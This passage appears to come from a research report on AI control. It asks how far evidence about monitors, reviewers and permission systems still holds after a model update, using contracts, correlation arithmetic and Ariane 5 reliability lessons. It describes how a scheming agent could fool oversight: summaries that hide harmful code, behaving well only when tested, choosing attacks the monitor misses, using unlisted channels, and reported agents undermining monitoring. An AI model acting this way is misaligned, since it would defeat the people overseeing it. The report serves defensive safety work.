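| The reviewers' catch rate | The population, and the assumption that both models explain their code equally persuasively | Collect again |
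| The time staff need to shut down an agent | Nothing, but the new agent may work faster | Keep, and compare it with the new agent's speed |

Nearly all the evidence that still applies concerns the test procedure or the company's infrastructure. The red team has to start over, so reusing that evidence saves only a modest amount of work. Replacing only the monitor would leave more of the evidence intact. The company could run the new monitor on recorded attacks, much as OpenAI replayed its July incident, and would need new attacks mainly to look for weaknesses that the old monitor didn't have.

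A link can also fail when all five fields match. In another of the paper's examples, reviewers catch 90% of the defects in drafts from several systems. The weaker systems mostly invent citations, which reviewers easily spot, while the stronger ones mostly omit a case that the memo should have cited. The average would be 90% if 82% of all the defects were invented citations and reviewers caught 99% of those but only half of the omissions. Reviewers would then catch only half the defects of a strong system whose only mistakes were omissions. In a control evaluation, the average detection rate could mislead in the same way if a new model used more of the attacks that the monitor is worst at catching.

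Comparing the fields is largely clerical work that software could help with, but recognising that the type of defect matters takes knowledge of the subject. The paper acknowledges that evaluators may fail to anticipate an important difference. Small oversights in partial re-tests could also add up over successive versions.

### A contract for an agent, a monitor and a reviewer

Software engineers have a stricter way to reuse evidence about parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part of a system guarantees a property provided that its surroundings meet stated assumptions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, meaning that component C guarantees G under assumption A. In the simplest case, one component guarantees A without assuming anything, and a second guarantees G if A is true. Together they guarantee G:

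⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ C₂ ⟨G⟩, therefore ⟨true⟩ C₁ and C₂ together ⟨G⟩

An engineer who replaces C₂ then needs to check only the new C₂, provided that it assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one. The evidence for the rest of the system remains valid because the other components relied only on the contract.

For ordinary software, a program can sometimes prove that a part meets its contract. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents direct the work and a formal checker verifies individual functions against their contracts, within set bounds. Contracts can also cover an agent's tool use. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a policy service must supply valid authorisation information, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. Software checks the contract during each run and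 distinguishes violations from obligations that are still pending. This check stays useful across updates because it applies to whichever model makes the tool calls.

A contract for a coding agent whose work goes to a monitor and a human reviewer might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in its sandbox | Nobody has altered the permission system | The agent can change the product only by submitting code for review, and the system logs every action |
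| Monitor | The log is complete, the agent cannot edit it, and the agent hides its actions no better than the models in the monitor's tests | The monitor flags at least 90% of harmful changes before anyone accepts them |
| Human reviewer | The reviewer sees the code before the agent's explanation and has enough time for each change | The reviewer rejects at least 90% of harmful changes, including at least 90% of those that the monitor missed |

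The first guarantee describes what the sandbox lets the agent do, because a promise from a scheming model would be worthless. The sandbox also supplies the complete log that the monitor relies on.

The other two guarantees are harder to establish. Evaluators can only estimate a 90% detection rate from a sample of attacks, and the rate may fall when the attacks change. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes an open challenge in adapting contracts to language models' unpredictable outputs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for contracts that allow for probabilities. Such contracts would suit a monitor better than absolute guarantees, but evaluators would still have to measure the probabilities.

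Contracts can also be circular, with each part's guarantee depending on the guarantees of the others. For example, the permission system may keep the agent away from the monitor while the monitor checks for tampering with the permission system. This can work, but a single breach may disable both. Similarly, one of OpenAI's agents undermined monitoring and its automated test together.

### How two 10% miss rates combine

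The reviewer's guarantee covers changes that the monitor missed because separate tests of the two don't show how they perform together. Suppose that the monitor and the reviewer each check every change, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. A harmful change gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the monitor missed)

If their misses are independent, the second factor is also 10%, and 1% of harmful changes get through.

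To save time, the company then has the agent summarise each change, and both the monitor and the reviewer work from that summary. Suppose the summary leaves out the harmful part in 10% of the test attacks, and both catch everything the summary mentions. Each still misses 10% of harmful changes, so testing them separately would show no difference. But they now miss the same ones, so 10% get through.

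Partial overlap also matters. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the rate for independent misses.

The company can detect the overlap without running a larger test. If 200 harmful changes go through both checks, the monitor and the reviewer will each miss about 20, with or without the shared summary. About 2 changes will get past both if the misses are independent, and about 20 if they coincide completely. To tell these cases apart, evaluators must give the monitor and the reviewer the same changes and record both results for each change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* makes a similar point about benchmark reports, which can give a total without the detail needed for a later inference.

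If the agent is scheming, even 10% may be far too low, because the agent writes the summary and could leave out the harmful part every time. Both checks would then miss every harmful change. With the written contracts, the company would have seen the problem before it ran any test. The new interface breaks the monitor's contract, which assumes a log that the agent cannot edit, and the reviewer's contract, which assumes that the reviewer sees the code first.

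### Hazards in companies' internal coding systems

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for hazards that arise from interactions between the parts of such a system. The team, which includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the AI risk organisation SaferAI, studied how AI companies use coding agents internally. They modelled a generic company from public documents and applied three hazard-analysis methods designed for systems whose parts can interact dangerously even if none of them fails.

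| Method | What it examines | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Whether published plans give every control a responsible person and a source of feedback | The documents name someone who can authorise early deployment, but nobody who can reverse it |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | How a command could cause harm by being absent, wrong or badly timed | Staff shut down an agent too late because the approval procedure is slow |
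| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | How ordinary variation in people's and machines' work could combine to cause harm | Reviewers and monitors gradually become less strict for the same reasons |

One of the FRAM findings is that when a company replaces its model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while its monitor's settings still suit the previous model. A list of changed parts would leave out the monitor, because nobody has touched it. In the contract above, the monitor's assumption about how well the agent hides its actions may no longer be true. An incremental evaluation should therefore follow assumptions from one part to another, beyond the parts that engineers edited.

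The STPA analysis includes a rule that the company must detect when a model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what the safeguards can handle, and then either improve the safeguards or restrict the model. The rule is sensible, but detecting the mismatch requires some test of the new model with the old monitor.

Carlucci and colleagues also worry about the explanation that an agent submits with its code. A reviewer who reads it before or alongside the code may confirm the agent's stated intention instead of judging the code independently. The team argues that this affects careful reviewers too, so giving them more time would not be enough. If the monitor relies on the same explanation, the company may be closer to the 10% case than the 1% case.

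Timing can also undermine the combination. In the public accounts the team used, monitoring of internal agents happened after a session had ended, so a reviewer could accept the code before the monitor's score arrived. The monitor might then detect harmful changes very well but prevent very few of them. This would break the contract's guarantee that the monitor flags changes before anyone accepts them, without affecting the monitor's measured detection rate.

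Gradual weakening of controls is harder to notice because there may be no single update to assess. In the team's model, one set of company policies determines the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds. Over several months, staff may grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never find anything and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision could pass an incremental review because it changes little, but together they weaken several safeguards. The team recommends tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the coverage of monitoring and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. A company could set limits on these measures and re-test the whole system when any measure crosses its limit.

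These hazards are hypotheses that the team derived from public documents, not observations from a real company. The team used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which a scheming agent would not be. The method is therefore better at finding ordinary weaknesses that a schemer could exploit than at predicting how it would exploit them.

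### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case built on such contracts needs revision whenever an assumption fails. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes developing a case as an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification. Proposals such as "Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI" apply this idea to the most advanced models, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* builds on it by linking safety claims to live measurements. It also proposes a registry of each verified version of a case, so that oversight bodies could trace changes.

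Measurements taken during deployment can prompt an unplanned revision of a safety argument. For automated vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends using data from the road to show when the argument may need an update. The warning has to come before the argument fails, because a deployed vehicle should never be without a valid one. For a coding agent, useful measurements would be the share of activity that is monitored and the delay before an alert. A count of harmful incidents would be less useful, because a careful schemer would not add to it.

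Two reviewers of DeepMind's safety case later helped write one with an explicit rule for updates. The case, presented in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), concerns a hypothetical robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, including after any updates. Within that limit, the case allots 1 in 40,000 to harm from scheming.

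The evidence about code oversight applies only to one model version, one scaffold and one set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can no longer merge code into the product and may only propose changes until the new configuration passes its tests. This boundary is easier to apply than DeepMind's informal one, because an engineer only has to notice that the configuration has changed, not decide whether the change is significant.

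Restricting the agent allows time for testing, but a person may still accept a harmful proposal, so the review process has to work during this period too. The restriction also makes the agent much less useful if updates are frequent. With one update a month and two weeks of testing for each, the agent would be unable to merge code about half the time.

The case depends heavily on the safeguards not failing together. Suppose the agent makes one serious attempt at sabotage, code review misses such an attempt 1 time in 100, and the robot's physical limits fail to prevent the harm 1 time in 400. If these failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1 in 40,000. If every failure of the physical limits coincides with a failure of code review, it is 1 in 400, a hundred times higher. This is why Barrett and colleagues want the physical limits to work independently of the software. They also list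 possible shared failures within code oversight as an open problem of high severity.

They propose several ways to test for shared failures. Evaluators would measure whether different checking tools miss the same defects, and would not count a tool as independent if the agent helped build it. Two people would review each safety-relevant change, without seeing the agent's explanation on the first pass. A trial would compare these reviewers with others who saw the explanation, which would also test the concern that Carlucci and colleagues raise. None of this evidence exists yet, and they present the case as grounds for funding more work, not for deploying the agent.

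### A model that looks for unlisted connections

All of these methods start from a list of parts and the connections between them. A scheming model could benefit from finding connections that nobody listed. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they exchanged messages through a shared package service. A contract that described the service only as a source of software would have omitted this use, and separate tests of the sandbox and the service might have missed it.

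Each new component could connect to every existing one. The diagram of DeepMind's system had eleven components, which form 55 possible pairs, and a twelfth would add 11 more. An incremental evaluation that tests only the intended connection could leave ten of the new pairs unexamined, though many of these will be harmless. Connections can also involve more than two parts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that collusion and failures that spread between agents can't be reduced to the properties of individual agents, and it finds no general method for verifying multi-agent systems part by part.

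Developers can reply that they don't need to predict every connection if they block any that isn't on the list. An unlisted connection then fails when the agent tries to use it, whether or not anyone thought to test it. Barrett and colleagues base their code oversight design on this principle. They assume an adversary that writes code at least as well as the best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over many changes. Its only limit is that it cannot write to the systems that check its work or to the records that trace each change to an approved request.

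This is a strong reply because a limit on permissions doesn't depend on the model's intentions and usually still applies after an update. If an agent has no write access to the monitor, replacing the model doesn't grant that access, and a quick test can confirm that the limit still works. By contrast, a claim that the model wouldn't tamper with the monitor needs new evidence for every new model.

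But the permission system has to enforce the limit, and a more capable model may find a flaw in it, as OpenAI's agents did in the package service. In the invented robotics company, a rule keeps the agent away from the safety case and the review process, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no technical barrier enforces it yet. Carlucci and colleagues describe, among other failures, an agent that keeps an old access credential after staff have reduced its permissions. A test in which the agent tries to use its old access would catch this failure, which would not show up in the new settings.

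Updates to the permission system therefore need much more testing than their size suggests, because so many other results depend on it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* similarly warns that after a system revises its own validation or access rules, developers have to reassess whether existing protections still work.

Permissions also can't close a connection that the agent needs for its job. A coding agent has to submit code, and reviewers have to read it. Even if the company withholds the agent's explanation, the short description attached to a change can steer a reviewer's attention. Several changes may also be harmless separately but dangerous together, so a contract that covers each change individually would not be enough. Barrett and colleagues propose analysing the agent's full history of contributions for such combinations, but they note that this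 control has no standard precedent for setting a target. After a model update, a red team should spend most of its time on these connections, because the permission system can't block them and their risk depends on the model's skill.

The red team should see the whole contract and try to break its assumptions, including those about parts the update did not touch. A company can check how thorough the search is by planting ten unlisted connections in a test copy of the system. If the red team finds only eight of the ten, it has probably missed some real ones too. Finding all ten would be encouraging but far from conclusive, because the company can plant only connections that its own staff have thought of.

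## What software engineering shows about replacing a tested version

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight because its engineers assumed that guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4 would still work almost unchanged. The new rocket's path took one number in the software out of range. Researchers in software reliability have since calculated how much confidence in a tested version can carry over to its replacement. Their results are useful for AI updates, but they assume that nothing in the system is looking for cases the tests missed.

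### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, then broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The rocket carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software, so one could take over if the other failed. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

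One part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight. This let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

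The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed. The specification called for the processor to shut down after any such error, so the backup unit stopped, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

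The second unit was no help because it ran the same code on the same flight. The engineers had designed the backup for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. A monitor and a reviewer who both rely on an agent's own summary can likewise fail together if the summary is wrong.

### An invariant that depended on the old trajectory

The software was safe only if the number stayed in range for as long as the alignment function ran. This invariant held on Ariane 4 because the rocket's trajectory kept horizontal velocity low enough during the first 40 seconds. Nothing in the code enforced it. Further successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem, because none of them could have taken the number out of range.

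The engineers had looked for faults of this kind and identified seven variables that could cause a failed conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that the three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that they had checked this against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code contained no explanation for leaving the variables unprotected, so an outside reviewer had little chance of noticing the assumption.

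A rough calculation could have revealed the risk. If the number grows in proportion to horizontal velocity, any value that used more than a fifth of the available range on Ariane 4 would overflow on Ariane 5.

Engineers had tested the unit for environmental conditions beyond those they expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. They could have done this by feeding it simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation, and the board says such a test would have exposed the failure. Simulations of the whole flight could also have exposed it if they had included the real units, as originally planned. In 1992, however, the project decided to use software models of the units, partly because it considered the units fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but thought it risky to assume that separate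 tests, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for the new rocket. After the accident, a simulation with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

The board's recommendations translate fairly directly to AI agents. The last column of the table is an inference from them.

| Check | What it would have done for Ariane 5 | Equivalent after an AI update |
|---|---|---|
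| State the limits of a reused part | Shown that the unit could not handle high horizontal velocity early in the flight | State the session lengths, tools and agent speeds that the monitor's tests covered |
| Compare those limits with the new conditions | Predicted the overflow | Compare them with the new agent's actual sessions |
| Test the real part under the new conditions | Exposed the shutdown | Run the real monitor on full-length sessions by the new agent |
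| Switch off functions that the new system does not need | Stopped the alignment software at lift-off | Remove old tools and credentials |

Session length is one limit that developers should state. Anthropic's monitor caught fewer attacks when they came after a long stretch of harmless work, so a detection rate measured in short sessions may not hold for an agent that works all day.

The board also preferred to treat software as faulty until the best current methods show that it is correct. It criticised the project for assuming that software is correct until someone shows it to be at fault. By the board's standard, a developer reusing a control result would have to show that the invariant still holds, rather than wait for a critic to show that it doesn't.

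### Two sources of doubt about a replacement

The Ariane 5 project had good evidence about the old system and poor evidence that the software would work as well on the new rocket. A developer who reuses a risk bound after an update has to consider both kinds of evidence. If "old" and "new" stand for the true risks of the two versions and b is the bound, then:

P(new > b) ≤ P(old > b) + P(new > old)

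If the new version's risk exceeds b, then either the old version's risk did too, or the old version was within the bound and the new one is riskier. The two terms on the right cover these two cases.

With 5% doubt about the old bound and 10% doubt that the new version is no worse, doubt about the new bound is at most 15%, whether or not the two doubts are independent. Proving independence would lower this limit only to 14.5%.

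Every further update adds another comparison. After three updates with 10% doubt each, the limit is 5% plus 30%, or 35%. The table shows how the total grows if nobody runs a new full test.

| Updates since the last full test | 5% doubt about the old bound, 10% per update | No doubt about the old bound, 10% per update | 5% doubt about the old bound, 2% per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 7% |
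| 3 | 35% | 30% | 11% |
| 5 | 55% | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | No useful limit | No useful limit | 25% |

More testing of the old version can reduce only the first term. For example, 300 failed attacks leave about 5% doubt that the success rate is below 1%, if the developer initially treated every rate as equally likely. 3,000 failed attacks would nearly eliminate this doubt, but the doubt about the new version could still be 10%, or 30% after three updates.

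A developer can lower the total doubt about the bound by improving the comparisons between versions or by testing the current version directly. If a new control evaluation of the third update leaves 5% doubt, the total falls from 35% to 5%.

### How unreliable a replacement could be

The inequality limits the chance that a new version exceeds the bound, but not how far above the bound it could be. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated a worst case for systems such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. They measured risk as the probability that a system fails when it is needed.

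In the simplest form of their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a confidence in a bound on the old system's failure rate and a confidence that the new system is no worse. The method does not require a probability for every possible failure rate. Of all the probability distributions that fit the assessor's statements, it uses the one with the highest expected failure probability.

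In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. There is at least an 89% chance that both beliefs are true. In the worst case, the new system fails once in 1,000 demands if they are, and every time if they aren't:

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

The expected failure probability is therefore about 1 in 9, roughly 110 times the old bound. The table shows how different kinds of further evidence would change that probability.

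| Evidence | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| The beliefs above, with no tests of the new system | 0.111 |
| Certainty about the old system's bound | 0.101 |
| Certainty that the new system is no worse | 0.011 |
| The original beliefs and 10 tests of the new system without a failure | 0.0051 |
| The original beliefs and 1,000 such tests | 0.00104 |

Ten successful tests of the new system help far more than complete certainty about the old system's bound, because the initial worst case is so extreme. A system that fails every time can't pass any test, and one that fails half the time would pass all ten only about once in 1,000 tries.

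The result can't fall below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because the stated beliefs allow for an old system that fails exactly once in 1,000 demands and a new one that is no better. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs evidence that the old system was much better than its bound, or even free of faults. That might be possible for a simple permission check, but not for a monitor that is known to miss attacks.

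Littlewood and colleagues also warn against taking everything known about the old system as the starting point for the new one and then updating it with the new test results. This is too optimistic even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the worst-case probability of failure after 100,000 successful tests is 0.000026, but this method gives about 0.000009, a third as much. If the old system was poor, its replacement may be just good enough to pass the tests and still fail more often than the method predicts.

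These results assume that the tests are independent and representative of real use, and that both systems operate in the same environment. The numbers are illustrative, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which an assessor has quantified their confidence that a replacement is no worse. They suggest 50% as a cautious figure for a bug fix, because programmers fix bugs to reduce failures and usually succeed. Adding safety checks or monitoring to an existing system can justify much higher confidence, but not 100%, because the addition may introduce a design fault.

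AI developers can't simply adopt the 50% figure for a new model. They usually release a new model to offer more capability, and a more capable model may be better at evading safeguards. Even 50% may therefore be too high for control risk, and in the example it would already put the worst case at about 0.51 before any tests. Adding a second monitor and changing nothing else is much closer to the favourable case.

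Regulators in other fields already rely on such comparisons. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule resembles these. Littlewood and colleagues found that such ideas were common in practice but that nobody seemed to have defined them formally or studied their consequences.

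The same mathematics should also apply when the software stays the same and the environment changes. The assessor then needs confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5 as a case where this belief was wrong. Ariane 4's successful flights were evidence for the first term of the inequality, but the problem was in the second term, which concerns the change of environment.

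### From nuclear plants to driverless cars

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing of a driverless car as support for a reliability claim only if engineers ran the tests on the same version of the software. It says a statistical model may give some confidence in a new version. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) developed this approach further in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, for cars whose software changes after a period of safe driving. Their argument still needs grounds for believing that the change was an improvement.

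The records have to be detailed enough to support that belief. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously. They consider a car's safety monitor whose error records may not specify whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger.

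This distinction also matters for an AI monitor. Suppose on the same set of tests, the old monitor raises 90 false alarms and misses 10 attacks, while its replacement raises 30 false alarms and misses 30 attacks. Total errors fall from 100 to 60, but missed attacks triple. A developer who recorded only the total would conclude the replacement was better.

### Bounds across repeated updates

Littlewood and colleagues consider a single replacement. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, look at robots that improve themselves over many rounds. A bound for one round, they point out, is not a guarantee for the robot's lifetime. If δₖ is a valid upper limit on the probability of a safety violation in round k, then over K rounds:

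P(at least one violation) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

This sum limits the chance of an actual violation, whereas the earlier inequality limits the chance that a bound is wrong. With a limit of 1% per round, the limit for twelve monthly rounds is 12%. To keep the yearly total to 1%, a developer would need a limit of about 0.08% per round. If a round involved only one attempt at harm, establishing that limit with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 failed attacks per round, instead of the 300 needed for a 1% limit.

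Each of the twelve limits would also have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 60%. Keeping that overall chance to 5% would raise the number of failed attacks needed to about 6,600 per round. Few developers could run that many independent attacks every month, which is a strong argument for safeguards whose evidence doesn't depend on the model.

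The sum does not require the rounds to be independent, but each limit must be valid for the system in that round. Zhou and colleagues stress that estimates from obsolete models can't provide these limits. If a developer measured 1% for the first version and assumed 1% for the next eleven, eleven of the twelve limits in the sum would be guesses.

Repeated updates also make a reused test less reliable. If a developer tries 20 unacceptable versions against the same test, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Zhou and colleagues recommend collecting fresh evidence or applying a statistical correction. Keeping the test secret from the system that proposes updates isn't enough, because the verdicts can still influence later proposals.

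A clean safety record can hide a change in an agent's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues want robot logs to distinguish proposed actions from executed ones, because frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful actions, and the old version of an agent attempts five a month while the new version attempts fifty. The expected number that get past the safeguard rises from 0.05 to 0.5 a month. Both versions could still easily go a month without causing harm, so a developer who logged only completed actions would probably see no difference.

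The total also has to include risk from testing itself, such as harm during trials of versions that the developer later rejects. This is a concern for AI agents because the Anthropic and OpenAI intrusions of 2026 happened during evaluations. Testing every update thoroughly therefore adds some risk, especially if the test environment is poorly isolated.

### Ordinary faults do not search for the untested case

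The fault in Ariane 5 would have caused no harm on Ariane 4's trajectory, and the software could not change the trajectory to trigger it. A scheming model, however, might look for conditions in which its safeguards fail, or wait for them. The reliability results depend on tests that represent real use, and such a model could make real use differ from the tests.

For example, the worst case of 0.111 fell to 0.0051 after ten successful tests because a very unreliable system would probably have failed at least one. But a model that recognised every test and behaved well would pass all ten however dangerous it was in real use. Its passes would provide no evidence, and the worst case would still be 0.111 even after 10,000 of them. Telling the model to attack, as a red team does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the model may hold back during the test or attack in a different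 way in deployment.

A model's ability to choose its route of attack also changes what "no worse" should mean. Suppose a test contains ten equally common kinds of attack. The old monitor misses 5% of each kind, while its replacement misses 1% of nine kinds and 30% of the tenth. The replacement looks better because it misses only 3.9% on average. But if the model knows or discovers which kind works best, the relevant miss rate rises from 5% to 30%. A comparison for control purposes should therefore show that the new version is no worse against each kind of attack, including any that the update has made possible.

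The inequality still holds for a scheming model if "old" and "new" mean the probability of harm when the model uses its best available attack. It depends only on logic, not on how failures arise. But P(new > old) is difficult to estimate, because averaging over random tests no longer gives the right value.

Faults in ordinary software also become more dangerous when an AI agent can search for them. Suppose a permission system fails on one input in a million and receives 1,000 random inputs a day. The fault will appear about once every three years, but an agent that can read the code or experiment with the system might find a failing input in a day. A long record of normal use is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will withstand a capable agent. OpenAI's agents, for example, found previously unknown flaws in a package service that had presumably handled ordinary requests without trouble.

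The reliability results are still useful for ordinary mistakes. Google found that misunderstanding and overeagerness caused most of the events its monitors flagged, and representative tests can estimate the rate of such mistakes reasonably well. A developer could therefore keep separate estimates for accidents and deliberate attacks. A month of normal use would be good evidence for the accident estimate, but the attack estimate would require a new search for attacks.

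Ariane's engineers could have exposed the fault with a single realistic simulation because they knew the planned trajectory in advance. Developers can't do the same for an AI agent because they don't know which path a scheming model will take. They have to use permissions to block as many paths as possible and have the red team search the rest.
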